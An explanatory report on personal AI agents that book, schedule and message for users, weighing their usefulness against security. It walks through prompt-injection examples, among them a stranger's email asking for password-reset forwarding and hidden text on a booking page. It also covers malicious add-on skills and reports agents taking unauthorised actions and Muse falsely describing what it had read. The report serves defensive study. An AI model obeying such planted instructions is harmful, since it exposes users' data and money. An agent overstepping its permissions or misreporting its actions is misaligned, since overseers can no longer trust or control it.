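# Capability and safety trade-offs in AI assistants that book, schedule and send messages for their users

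## What these assistants do and why their access creates risk

In 2026 several large technology companies began to offer AI assistants that act through a person's own accounts. Each assistant connects a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a response, to the person's inbox, calendar, chats and a means of payment. It can then answer an email, move a meeting or book a table, often while the person is doing something else. Examples are Google's Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, and OpenClaw, a free program that people install themselves.

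An assistant's access to its user's accounts makes it useful, but also creates most of the danger. An assistant that can send email can send the wrong email, or one that a stranger has tricked it into sending. A company can reduce the risk by connecting fewer accounts, but then the assistant does less. Making the assistant ask before acting uses up attention that the user hoped to save, and testing for longer delays the launch. Not every protection has these drawbacks, and some make it reasonable to hand over more work than before.

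### How an assistant carries out an errand

Suppose a user and five friends have been planning a Friday dinner in a group chat. The user asks the assistant to read the chat, check the calendar, book a table for six, pay the deposit and message the guests with the time and place.

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, break OpenClaw down into its working parts. Other products differ in the details, but the basic cycle is much the same:

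1. A message arrives. The user writes it in a channel, meaning a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The part of the program that connects to the channel puts the message into a standard format, and a component called the gateway checks who sent it and routes it onward.
2. The program gathers context. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program assembles everything the model will need: the new message, the recent conversation, stored facts about the user, and a list of the available tools.
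3. The model chooses a tool. Instead of a reply to the user, it writes a request in a fixed format, for example for Friday's calendar entries.
4. The tool acts. Ordinary software carries out the request by querying the calendar service, opening a web page or submitting a form.
5. The result returns to the model. The program adds it to the context, and the model chooses again.

The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or stops to ask the user something. On one pass, the model fetches the group chat, which shows that one friend can't come before 7:00. On the next, it finds that the user is free from 6:00. The restaurant has no table for six people at 7:00, so the model tries 7:30. Nobody could have scripted these steps beforehand, because each depends on the result of the last.

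OpenClaw can also work from a plan. Wang and colleagues describe one method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and another in which it draws up a whole plan before it starts. Alternating suits errands that are hard to predict, but it also means that any text that comes back can change what the assistant does next.

A chatbot can give bad advice about restaurants, but a person reads the advice before anything happens. In *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, Shivam distinguishes a conventional chatbot, which mainly produces responses within a conversation, from an agent (the industry's word for a model that acts through tools), which works in outside services. Wang and colleagues add that OpenClaw also differs from a chatbot because it keeps a long-term memory across conversations and can reach the files, browser and command line of the computer it runs on. The boundary is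 blurry, since many chatbots now search the web or read connected accounts.

Unlike a chatbot that waits for a question, these assistants can also begin work without a new request. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts OpenAI's example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

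### From OpenClaw to dots

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 he was calling it Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a trademark complaint, so he renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, with easier installation and a new interface.

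OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a cloud machine, and the user picks the model behind it. People talk to it through messaging apps. They can extend it with add-ons called skills, which are instructions or code for new tasks, often from outsiders. It remains the most open of the four products and leaves the most for its user to set up and secure.

Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May 2026 at its I/O developer conference. Gizmodo (2026) presented it as Google's answer to OpenClaw. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes a shift from an assistant that answers questions to one that does work. Spark runs on Google's computers, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. It works with Gmail, Docs and Slides, repeats tasks on a schedule, and can sort through a school's emails for deadlines. Google also announced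 connections to Canva, OpenTable and Instacart, which Spark would start using within weeks. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) describes a dedicated Gmail address where Spark receives tasks. Moon's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* (2026) reports that Google opened Spark to subscribers in more countries in July.

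Muse followed on 8 September 2026. Users talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill in web forms and negotiate a bill, according to Meta, and it pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that creates a card number for a single purchase. Meta gives it a separate cloud computer for each user and a second program that controls what leaves it. Meta's own launch example comes close to the Friday errand: Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. (The model inside Muse has the name Muse Spark, and has nothing to do with Google's product.)

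According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026, at first for subscribers to some of its more expensive plans. Each dot has its own cloud computer. A month later OpenAI began letting some American users text their dots from an ordinary phone. In December it opened dots to subscribers on its $20 Plus plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists restaurant reservations through OpenTable, groceries through Instacart and, for American users, purchases through a wallet that hides the card details from the dot. OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address, so that a user can copy the dot into a scheduling thread and let it find a time for everyone.

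Google, Meta and OpenAI each describe some form of approval prompt, a request for the user's permission before the assistant takes an action. All three list sending email and spending money as actions that can require one. The companies evidently don't expect the model's judgement to be enough by itself.

### Why text can take control

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, coined the term prompt injection for an attack that places instructions in content the assistant reads, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a stranger who emails the assistant that its user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. The stranger doesn't have to break into anything, because reading email is the assistant's job. If the assistant complies, the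 stranger can use the reset messages to take over the user's other accounts.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it. A visitor who types part of a command where the site expects a surname can then make the database run it. Willison traces both attacks to programs that join strings of text together. Database programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

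Language models have no equally firm separation. The program combines the company's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts more authority than others. But this training can fail on wording that nobody anticipated, and attackers can forge the marks. Wang and colleagues cite work in which made-up role labels in outside content blurred the boundary between the user's words and a tool's output.

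Assistants are useful because they follow instructions, so removing that habit would not help. In the dinner errand, the assistant should act on "can we make it 7:30?" when a friend writes it in the group chat, but ignore "send me her home address" on a restaurant's web page. Both requests come from someone other than the user, so telling them apart requires understanding who is speaking, what the user wanted and what is normal at a restaurant.

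People sometimes confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the person trying to misuse the model.

Early injections were crude, and newer models resist them better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how attackers responded by borrowing from ordinary confidence tricks. Outside researchers reported one such attack to OpenAI in 2025, an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among routine action items, it claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI says that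 filters that scan for malicious text usually miss such messages because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

That 50% comes from one attack and one request on a 2025 product, so it is weak evidence about the average email or today's dots. OpenAI also reports that most of the data-stealing attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it designs its systems on the assumption that some will succeed. Results from the summer of 2026 support that caution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when testers put the attack directly into the chat, and higher ones when it arrived through tools and outside content, which assistants use routinely.

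A low failure rate also protects less when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred tries, someone who sends a hundred versions to the same inbox has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once, assuming the tries are independent. Real tries aren't independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures and improve. This is why Willison calls a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

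### The lethal trifecta

An injection can only do as much harm as the assistant's access allows. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

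If an assistant reads outside content, holds private data and can send messages, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make it find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of these three conditions closes that route. An assistant that reads hostile web pages but holds no private data has nothing to leak. If it holds private data but can't send anything, an attacker may still fool it but won't receive a copy of the data.

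Few users would notice that they had combined all three parts. An email account with permission to send has all three by itself. An assistant can also send out stolen text without writing a message, by putting it in the address of a web page or image it requests or in a link that the user clicks. Willison was especially worried about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for building connectors, which let an assistant read from or act in another service. MCP encourages people to combine connectors from different makers, each of which may look harmless alone. He also pointed to a single connector, for the code-hosting site GitHub, that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish text.

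Arranging the Friday dinner requires all three parts of the trifecta. The calendar is private, and so is much of the group chat. The assistant also reads untrusted content on the restaurant's web page and in the chat, where any of five other people can write a message or forward one from elsewhere. It sends information out when it books the table, pays the deposit and messages the guests.

An attack could look like an ordinary step in booking a table. A web page posing as a restaurant's booking site might include text, invisible to human visitors, asking that parties of six put the host's home address and the week's other appointments under "special requests". An assistant that has just read the user's calendar and is already filling in the form might include those details. The user would see a confirmed booking and have no reason to suspect that the assistant had disclosed them.

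Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. For this errand, that means the user has to do some of the work. If the assistant can't see the calendar, the user has to say which hours are free, which is a small loss. If it can't read the group chat, the user has to summarise who is coming and what they eat, which is most of the tedium. If it can't send anything, it can still suggest a restaurant and draft a message, but the user makes the booking. OpenAI's texting feature already has one such limit. A user can text a dot, but OpenAI says the feature doesn't give it access to the user's other text conversations. Someone whose friends make plans by text would have to copy the relevant messages across.

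The trifecta is a limited guide because it describes only the theft of data. An attacker can also get the assistant to delete the user's emails or pay a false invoice, and neither requires private data to leave the inbox. OpenAI uses two broader terms from security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or using a tool. In the dinner errand, the ability to pay the deposit is a sink even if the assistant has no private information about anyone.

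### Attackers, mistakes and misunderstood permissions

An assistant that books a group dinner can make costly mistakes without any attacker being involved. It might book the wrong Friday, or a table for five because the sixth guest answered late, and then pay a deposit that the restaurant won't return. The *Operator System Card*, which OpenAI published in January 2025 when it released its web-browsing agent Operator, lists prompt injection attacks and mistakes that are hard to reverse as separate risks.

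A more capable model doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. According to a summary of OpenAI's findings by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OpenAI's June 2026 flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence. A security vendor has reasons to stress bad news, and the finding doesn't give an error rate for dots, which OpenAI launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra. But the explanation is plausible. The persistence that makes an assistant keep looking when the first restaurant is full could also lead it to pay a deposit at a restaurant that nobody in the chat had agreed to.

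Users can also misunderstand the permissions they grant. Suppose a user thinks that calendar access shows the assistant only which hours she is free, when it also shows what each appointment is. The assistant then tells a group she is meeting that she can't come before seven because she is at a fertility clinic. This can happen without an attack or a factual error, because the user gave the assistant more access than she realized.

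OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the settings govern how ChatGPT uses an app once it has access. They don't change what the outside service has granted or override an employer's rules. A user who tightens one of these controls may believe she has tightened them all. Users can also misjudge their control over memory. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, a user can ask a dot not to use a piece of information but can't delete that one memory. To clear what the dot retains, she has to delete the dot, and this doesn't remove what ChatGPT has saved separately.

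Real cases can be hard to classify. In February 2026, newspapers reported on a computer science student who had set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do and to connect to websites for AI agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating platform and was screening possible matches. The assistant may have misjudged his wishes, or "explore" may have been a wider permission than he realised.

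Attacks, mistakes and user misunderstandings are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. An attacker looks for gaps in a defence, so one that works in 99% of ordinary cases may fail in the case he constructs. Mistakes aren't aimed at those gaps, so a check that catches most of them, or a booking that the user can cancel, removes most of the harm. These measures don't help much when a user misunderstands what she switched on. She needs settings that match what people expect, and a way to see what the assistant has read and done.

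### Two meanings of speed

Companies and reviewers use "speed" in two senses. Task speed is how quickly an assistant finishes a task and how little of the user's attention it needs to do so. Release speed is how soon a company makes a product or feature available to users.

Gangwar (2026), in *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster*, reported that Google made Spark noticeably faster in July 2026. The time an errand takes also depends on how long the assistant waits for the user's approval. If it finds a restaurant table in forty seconds but the user doesn't see the approval prompt for three hours, the errand takes three hours and the table may be gone. OpenAI reported in December that dots had become less likely to ask for permission that the user had already given.

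TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI unveiled dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI launched the assistant on the older GPT-6 Astra, three weeks after Meta launched Muse.

A safety measure can let a company launch sooner but slow the user down, or do the opposite. An approval prompt before every action is fairly quick to build, so a company can launch early, but it interrupts the user at each step of arranging a dinner. Restricting what the assistant can reach takes more engineering before launch but can reduce interruptions afterwards. OpenAI took a similar approach to the background research that dots do. Engadget reports that the tools for this research can only read, so they can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. A dot can therefore look through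 the calendar and inbox for a free Friday without asking, and it needs the user's attention only when it is time to book.

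## Choosing which accounts and add-ons to connect

Each account a user connects lets the assistant do more, but also increases the damage that an attacker or a mistake can cause. The benefit and the risk don't grow at the same rate. A calendar that shows only free hours saves the user some typing and reveals little, whereas an inbox may hold most of what she would hate a stranger to read. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. She said in an Associated Press story published by KSL that both the help and the risk depend on "which keys you hand over".

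An assistant can be useful with only a few low-stakes connections. In Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, a reporter connected Muse to only two accounts outside Meta, OpenTable and Spotify. Muse still set up price trackers, made a recipe book from saved Instagram videos and built a dashboard of the reporter's published work. The worst result was a poor playlist. This is one person's experience, and none of the tasks involved coordinating with other people. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* argues that dots, like other personal agents, work best with broad access because it lets them learn more about what the user prefers and considers a job well done.

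### What the dinner requires

For the Friday dinner, the assistant needs much narrower access than people often give it. The third column below describes a typical broad grant, not the default of any one product.

| Account | Access the errand needs | Access users often grant | Worst result of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Read one thread and post in it | Every conversation on the device | An attacker copies years of messages, or writes to friends in the user's name |
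| Calendar | Free and busy hours on one evening | Every event, with its title, place and guests | A stranger learns of medical appointments and when the house is empty |
| Email | None, or one confirmation from the restaurant | The whole mailbox, with permission to send | An attacker collects password-reset messages and takes over other accounts |
| Booking service | Search for tables and make one reservation | A signed-in account with contact details and past bookings | The assistant makes false bookings, or gives the user's address to an impostor |
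| Payment | One deposit, up to a set amount | A saved card with no limit except the bank's | The assistant pays a fraudster, perhaps more than once |

The assistant could arrange this dinner without email. Users connect email because other errands depend on it, and they usually leave it connected between errands. Email therefore adds some of the worst risks to the dinner errand, even though it matters least to it. The reporter at Engadget points out that connecting an inbox also gives the assistant any copy of an identity card, tax document or medical record that the user has ever emailed.

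### Permission scopes and why they are broad

When a user connects an account, the other service usually gives the assistant an access token, a string of characters that works as a key. The service attaches scopes to the token, which set what its holder may do. The names differ between services, but five kinds of permission matter most for a personal assistant:

- Read: see messages, events or files. This can expose private data, and it also lets in text that a stranger wrote.
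- Draft: prepare a message that stays in the account until the user sends it.
- Send: deliver a message to someone else, in the user's name.
- Delete: remove messages, events or files, perhaps for good.
- Pay: spend the user's money.

These permissions can be granted separately. An assistant could be allowed to post in the group chat but not read its history, which would be enough to announce the time and place. Arranging the dinner doesn't require permission to delete anything. Security engineers call granting only what a task requires "least privilege", and most would agree that assistants should follow it.

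The user's next request is hard to predict. A company that advertises an assistant for everything has a reason to ask for wide access at the start, since a missing permission could stop a later errand halfway. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the same pressure in businesses, writing in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that trial programmes fail when companies constrain agents so tightly that the agents become ineffective.

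Scopes also describe kinds of data and action, while people think in terms of purposes. A service can offer permission to read a calendar, but it can't easily limit that permission to whatever is relevant to Friday's dinner. A token granted to help plan the dinner would also work for reading next month's appointments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns businesses that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions the user has authorised.

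Some permissions are broad because they were designed for other software. The Full Disk Access setting on Macs lets a program read all the files on the computer, including Mail and Messages data. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, notes that Apple gives backup software as one reason for the setting. A backup program has to copy everything but doesn't normally interpret it. An assistant with the same permission can read a document, search for related ones and act on what it finds.

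Companies can sometimes narrow a permission by attaching a condition to it. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval. The assistant can then prepare a deposit without being free to use the user's card as it likes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

About ten months before it launched Muse, Meta published a rule for deciding which powers an agent may combine. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session, at least until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

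- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" means to alter something outside the conversation, for example by booking a table or deleting an email. Meta says that an agent shouldn't work autonomously on a task that requires all three properties. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide some other reliable check.

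The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is wider, so it also covers attacks that don't steal data.

The user's original dinner request has all three properties and all three parts of the trifecta. To let the assistant handle the request unsupervised, the user or the company has to give up one of the three properties.

Giving up untrusted input leaves [B] and [C]. The user tells the assistant that six people want to eat near the station at 7:30, and the assistant checks her calendar, books through a service that returns only names and times, and pays. She has to do the two most tedious parts of the job herself, working out from the group chat who can come and comparing restaurants on the open web. Meta's example of this pairing is an email assistant that processes messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Letting the assistant read the group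 chat on the same grounds would still expose it to untrusted input, because any of the five guests could paste in text from an untrustworthy page or lose control of an account.

If the assistant gives up access to private data instead, it keeps [A] and [C]. It can browse any restaurant's site and submit a booking form, but it can't see the calendar, the chat or the saved card. The user types in the details and pays the deposit herself. Meta suggests this pairing for a web research assistant that runs in a browser without the user's signed-in sessions and receives little private information beyond the request.

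With [A] and [B], the assistant can read everything but can't act alone. It reads the chat, finds a free evening and a suitable table, and then waits for approval. Meta's example is a travel assistant that asks a person to confirm any reservation or deposit. The travel assistant also can't visit web addresses it has put together itself, because an address can carry private data out. This choice keeps most of the assistant's intelligence, but the assistant can't finish the task unattended, so someone else may take the table if the user is in a meeting all afternoon.

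An assistant can change its pairing partway through a task. Meta describes an agent that starts on the open internet with no private data and then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. For the dinner, the assistant could first collect a list of restaurants and check the calendar only after it can no longer communicate externally. It could then recommend a table but not book one. A new session could make the booking if it received only the restaurant's name and the time. Giving it the first session's full notes would undo the protection, because they might include an attacker's text.

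### Objections to the rule

The most serious problem with the Rule of Two is that people want assistants that break it. McKerchar accepts that agents with only two of the properties can be valuable, but argues that people want an agent to read their data, understand the outside context and take action. He calls the resulting danger "the architectural cost of usefulness". Evoke Security (2025) complains that one pairing limits what the agent can do and that [A] with [B] shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". McKerchar's company and Evoke both sell security services, so they stand to gain if the rule isn't enough. Still, the dinner example supports them, because each pairing leaves some of the work to the user.

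Meta concedes part of this. In its post, it says that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Background work is a large part of what Meta now sells in Muse. Meta said it would research automated supervision for such cases, including agents that oversee other agents. Whether a product like Muse then follows the rule depends on how reliable that supervision is.

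Meeting the rule doesn't make an assistant safe in general, either. Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. An assistant with no private data can still read a malicious page and make twenty false reservations. One that can't act can still recommend a bad restaurant because of a hidden instruction. Meta does acknowledge in its text that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or lower-consequence injections such as misinformation.

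The rule also counts which properties an agent has without measuring the extent of each. A calendar that shows only free hours and an inbox going back fifteen years both give an agent property [B]. A company that follows the rule can still give an agent far more access than a task requires, which is why Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Reading in the background without acting

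OpenAI applies much the same idea to the work its dots do when nobody is watching. During background research, which OpenAI calls proactive research, a dot can only use the read-only tools described earlier and save private notes, according to the OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom in other work, but those rules can't loosen the limits on proactive research.

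In Meta's terms, proactive research has [A] (it processes untrusted input) and [B] (it can access private data) but not [C] (it can't change anything or communicate externally). The user loses almost nothing from the lack of [C], because she hadn't asked the dot to do anything yet. Requiring her approval for each email it read would have made the feature useless.

Saved notes are a weak point because they can carry an attack past the limits on a single session. Suppose the dot reads an email with hidden text claiming that the user always pays restaurant deposits to a certain account. The research tools can't pay anyone, but if the dot saves the claim as a note, a later session that can make payments may start with the false claim in its context. OpenAI says that any action a dot takes on its findings goes through the usual safety checks, so the note wouldn't be enough on its own to cause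 a payment. McKerchar still describes a poisoned memory of this kind as a backdoor that loads in every session, and recommends that companies log and monitor what agents write to memory.

A user who connects an account for one purpose may also make it available for other purposes. Search Engine Journal reports that dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's programming tool Codex share plugin permissions. Someone who connected her calendar to ChatGPT last year to ask occasional questions may not expect a dot to check it every night.

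### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

In late September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Meta's Muse agent had read his text messages, although he remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages and calendar. He was testing Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini that he kept for trying out new agents. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* recounts that he was texting a podcast co-host about the new iPhone when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good article. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about a column due on Monday, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

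*Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports on the Mac app, describes how Aten asked Muse how it got its information. Muse answered that it had seen "the notification previews, not your message history". Aten then found that the app had been syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He acknowledged that the row number doesn't show how many messages Muse read, but it is hard to reconcile with an app that saw only notifications.

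Meta denied that Muse could have done this without permission. Its spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that Muse can read messages only after a user turns on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector, and that the user can revoke access at any time. The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* reports both his reply and Aten's statement that he had not enabled Full Disk Access.

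Mac developer Manton Reece tested whether an app like Muse could read messages without permission. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's strictest restrictions. macOS blocked the app from reading the Messages database without Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database by controlling another program that had this access, macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece concludes that Muse probably can't read messages without permission, but that nobody can now determine exactly what went wrong.

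His test makes a secret bypass of macOS unlikely, but it can't show whether Aten clicked something without understanding it, or whether a setting changed in a way neither side has described. Muse's own explanation isn't much help. Reece believes the model made it up, and language models often give plausible but false accounts of their own behaviour. A user who wants to know what her assistant has read needs a record kept by the software around the model.

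Engadget quotes Aten's response to the suggestion that he had switched the feature on himself. He argued that even if he had, a company shouldn't build a product that catches its users unawares like this. That is a good answer, because a permission does little to protect people who don't know they have given it.

*Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026) reports that an optional messaging feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac, released in August, requires Full Disk Access, as Meta's app does. Both apps therefore need permission to read the entire disk, even to read a single message thread. PhoneArena adds that the ChatGPT feature can search users' message history, and that users can turn off the approval it normally requires before sending.

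Apple announced on 2 October that it would tighten these settings, and in November it released a test version of macOS 27.3 with the changes. Previously, one setting allowed an app to read and send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Apple split it in two, so that a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. Users can also make an app ask permission each time. Full Disk Access remains available, but Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a new warning screen that lists what the app will be able to do, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all of the user's data.

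The narrower settings have already annoyed early testers. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports complaints about a menu-bar indicator they can't dismiss, which appears whenever one app controls another. One called it "super annoying", especially for apps the tester had already approved. Apple also left existing permissions in place, so users don't have to set up every app again, but those who granted too much before the change still have to find and correct the setting themselves.

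### Encrypted messages and data already read

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had made a broader version of this objection eighteen months earlier, at the SXSW festival in March 2025. Her example, much like the dinner, was an agent that books a concert and tells the user's friends. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* reports her argument that the agent would need access to the browser, credit card, calendar and messages. To work across all of them, she said, it would need something that looks like root permission, which is an administrator's unlimited control over a computer.

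Whittaker is particularly concerned about end-to-end encryption, which Signal uses. The sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company in between can't read it. An assistant on one of those devices reads the unscrambled text. If the assistant then sends that text to a cloud server for a model to process, as Whittaker thinks is almost certain, the two people lose the privacy they expected, because another company's computers handle their message even though the encryption still worked in transit.

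Aten's case and Apple's response suggest that she was right about the trend, at least on the Mac, but she overstated how much access every assistant needs. An assistant in the cloud can connect to a calendar through one scope and to a booking service through another, without controlling the user's computer. Access to encrypted chats is harder to limit in this way. The messaging company has no readable copy of the messages, so it can't share just one thread. The assistant generally has to read the messages on the user's own device, where the available permissions may be very broad.

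This also affects the other five guests, because the assistant reads what all six wrote, though only one of them chose to install it. Rivera makes this point about friends and family who never explicitly agreed, and Apple raised the same concern about the people a user corresponds with.

A user cannot fully undo a connection. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history in less than a second. The user can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. Dots, for example, stop reading from an app when the user disconnects it, but they keep what they have saved.

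Companies and users have a reason to begin with narrow access, because disconnecting an account doesn't remove what the assistant has already learned from it. Connecting a calendar later takes a minute. The drawback is a slower start, with more errands that stop because the assistant lacks a permission.

### How add-ons work

People share OpenClaw's add-ons, or skills, through a public registry called ClawHub. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, describe a typical skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts, which are small programs.

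*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant uses installed skills. When a task comes up, the model reads the skills' descriptions. If one seems useful, the program loads its full instructions into the context, and the model follows them. Those instructions can direct it to read files, run commands or send messages. Any scripts run with the assistant's privileges, so a skill for booking restaurants may be able to reach whatever the user has connected for other purposes.

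An attacker can put harmful code in a skill's script or write harmful steps into its instructions. Yang and colleagues illustrate the second method with a skill for summarising spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address for "validation". A restaurant skill could upload the guest list in the same way, and a user who glanced at the file might take that step for a normal part of booking.

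An attack through a skill differs from the prompt injections described earlier because the assistant is supposed to obey skills. A model that gets better at ignoring instructions in web pages will still follow those in a skill its user installed.

Security engineers call this a supply-chain risk because the danger comes from something the user obtained from a supplier and trusted. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, observe that the victim brings the threat in through a routine installation, and that ratings and download counts don't reliably filter out malicious code. They also describe how an attacker stole the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used piece of software, and released a malicious version that affected OpenClaw installations. An author whose add-on relied on Axios could have passed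 on the attack without knowing it.

### How many add-ons are malicious

In February 2026 researchers uncovered ClawHavoc, a campaign that had placed hundreds of malicious skills on the ClawHub registry. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, cite an audit by the security firm Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, a count Koi later raised to 824 as the registry grew. The attacks included programs that steal passwords and commands that give an outsider control of the computer. A separate academic team, Liu and colleagues, examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Koc and colleagues then published automated verdicts on the skills that ClawHub listed on 31 May.

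| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The February and May figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the registry became forty times safer. Koi's first count covered a small registry during an attack, while Koc and colleagues looked only at the latest versions of skills still listed after the registry had grown much larger. The audits also used different tests, and classifying a skill as malicious is partly a matter of judgement. When Yang and colleagues rechecked Liu's 157 cases by hand, they confirmed 95 as malicious. They judged the others benign, risky but well-intentioned, or too ambiguous to classify.

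A further 37.8% of the skills in the May study received the verdict "suspicious". Koc and colleagues use this label to mean that someone should review the skill before trusting it, not that its author is a criminal. One example is a controller for Roku TV devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which contained poorly disclosed ways to send it commands through Telegram. The most common warning from NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, was that a skill had more authority than it needed. Many honest add-ons thus have the same fault as a connector with an overly broad scope.

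### What vetting catches

ClawHub now scans skills in three ways before listing them, according to Koc and colleagues. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines over the files, fixed rules detect dangerous patterns, and SkillSpector uses a language model to examine what the skill's instructions require. Another model assesses the results and produces a verdict. Cryptographic signatures were still a proposal when they wrote. These would let users confirm who published a skill and that nobody had altered it.

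The scanners' results seldom agree. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. Antivirus engines look for harmful code, but only about 10% of skills on the registry included any code files. For the rest, a scanner has to detect whether written instructions are deceptive. Zheng and colleagues cite another team's test in which simpler scanners that relied on known signatures or on meaning alone missed up to 89% of malicious skills.

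Better scanners still make mistakes that matter at this scale. Yang and colleagues tested six, and the best of those that registries use, a Cisco tool paired with the model Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. At those rates, in a registry of 10,000 skills with 30 malicious ones, about the share in the May study, the scanner would catch 28 or 29 of the malicious skills and also flag nearly 1,800 harmless ones. The real numbers would differ because many of the test skills were artificial, but most warnings would probably still be false.

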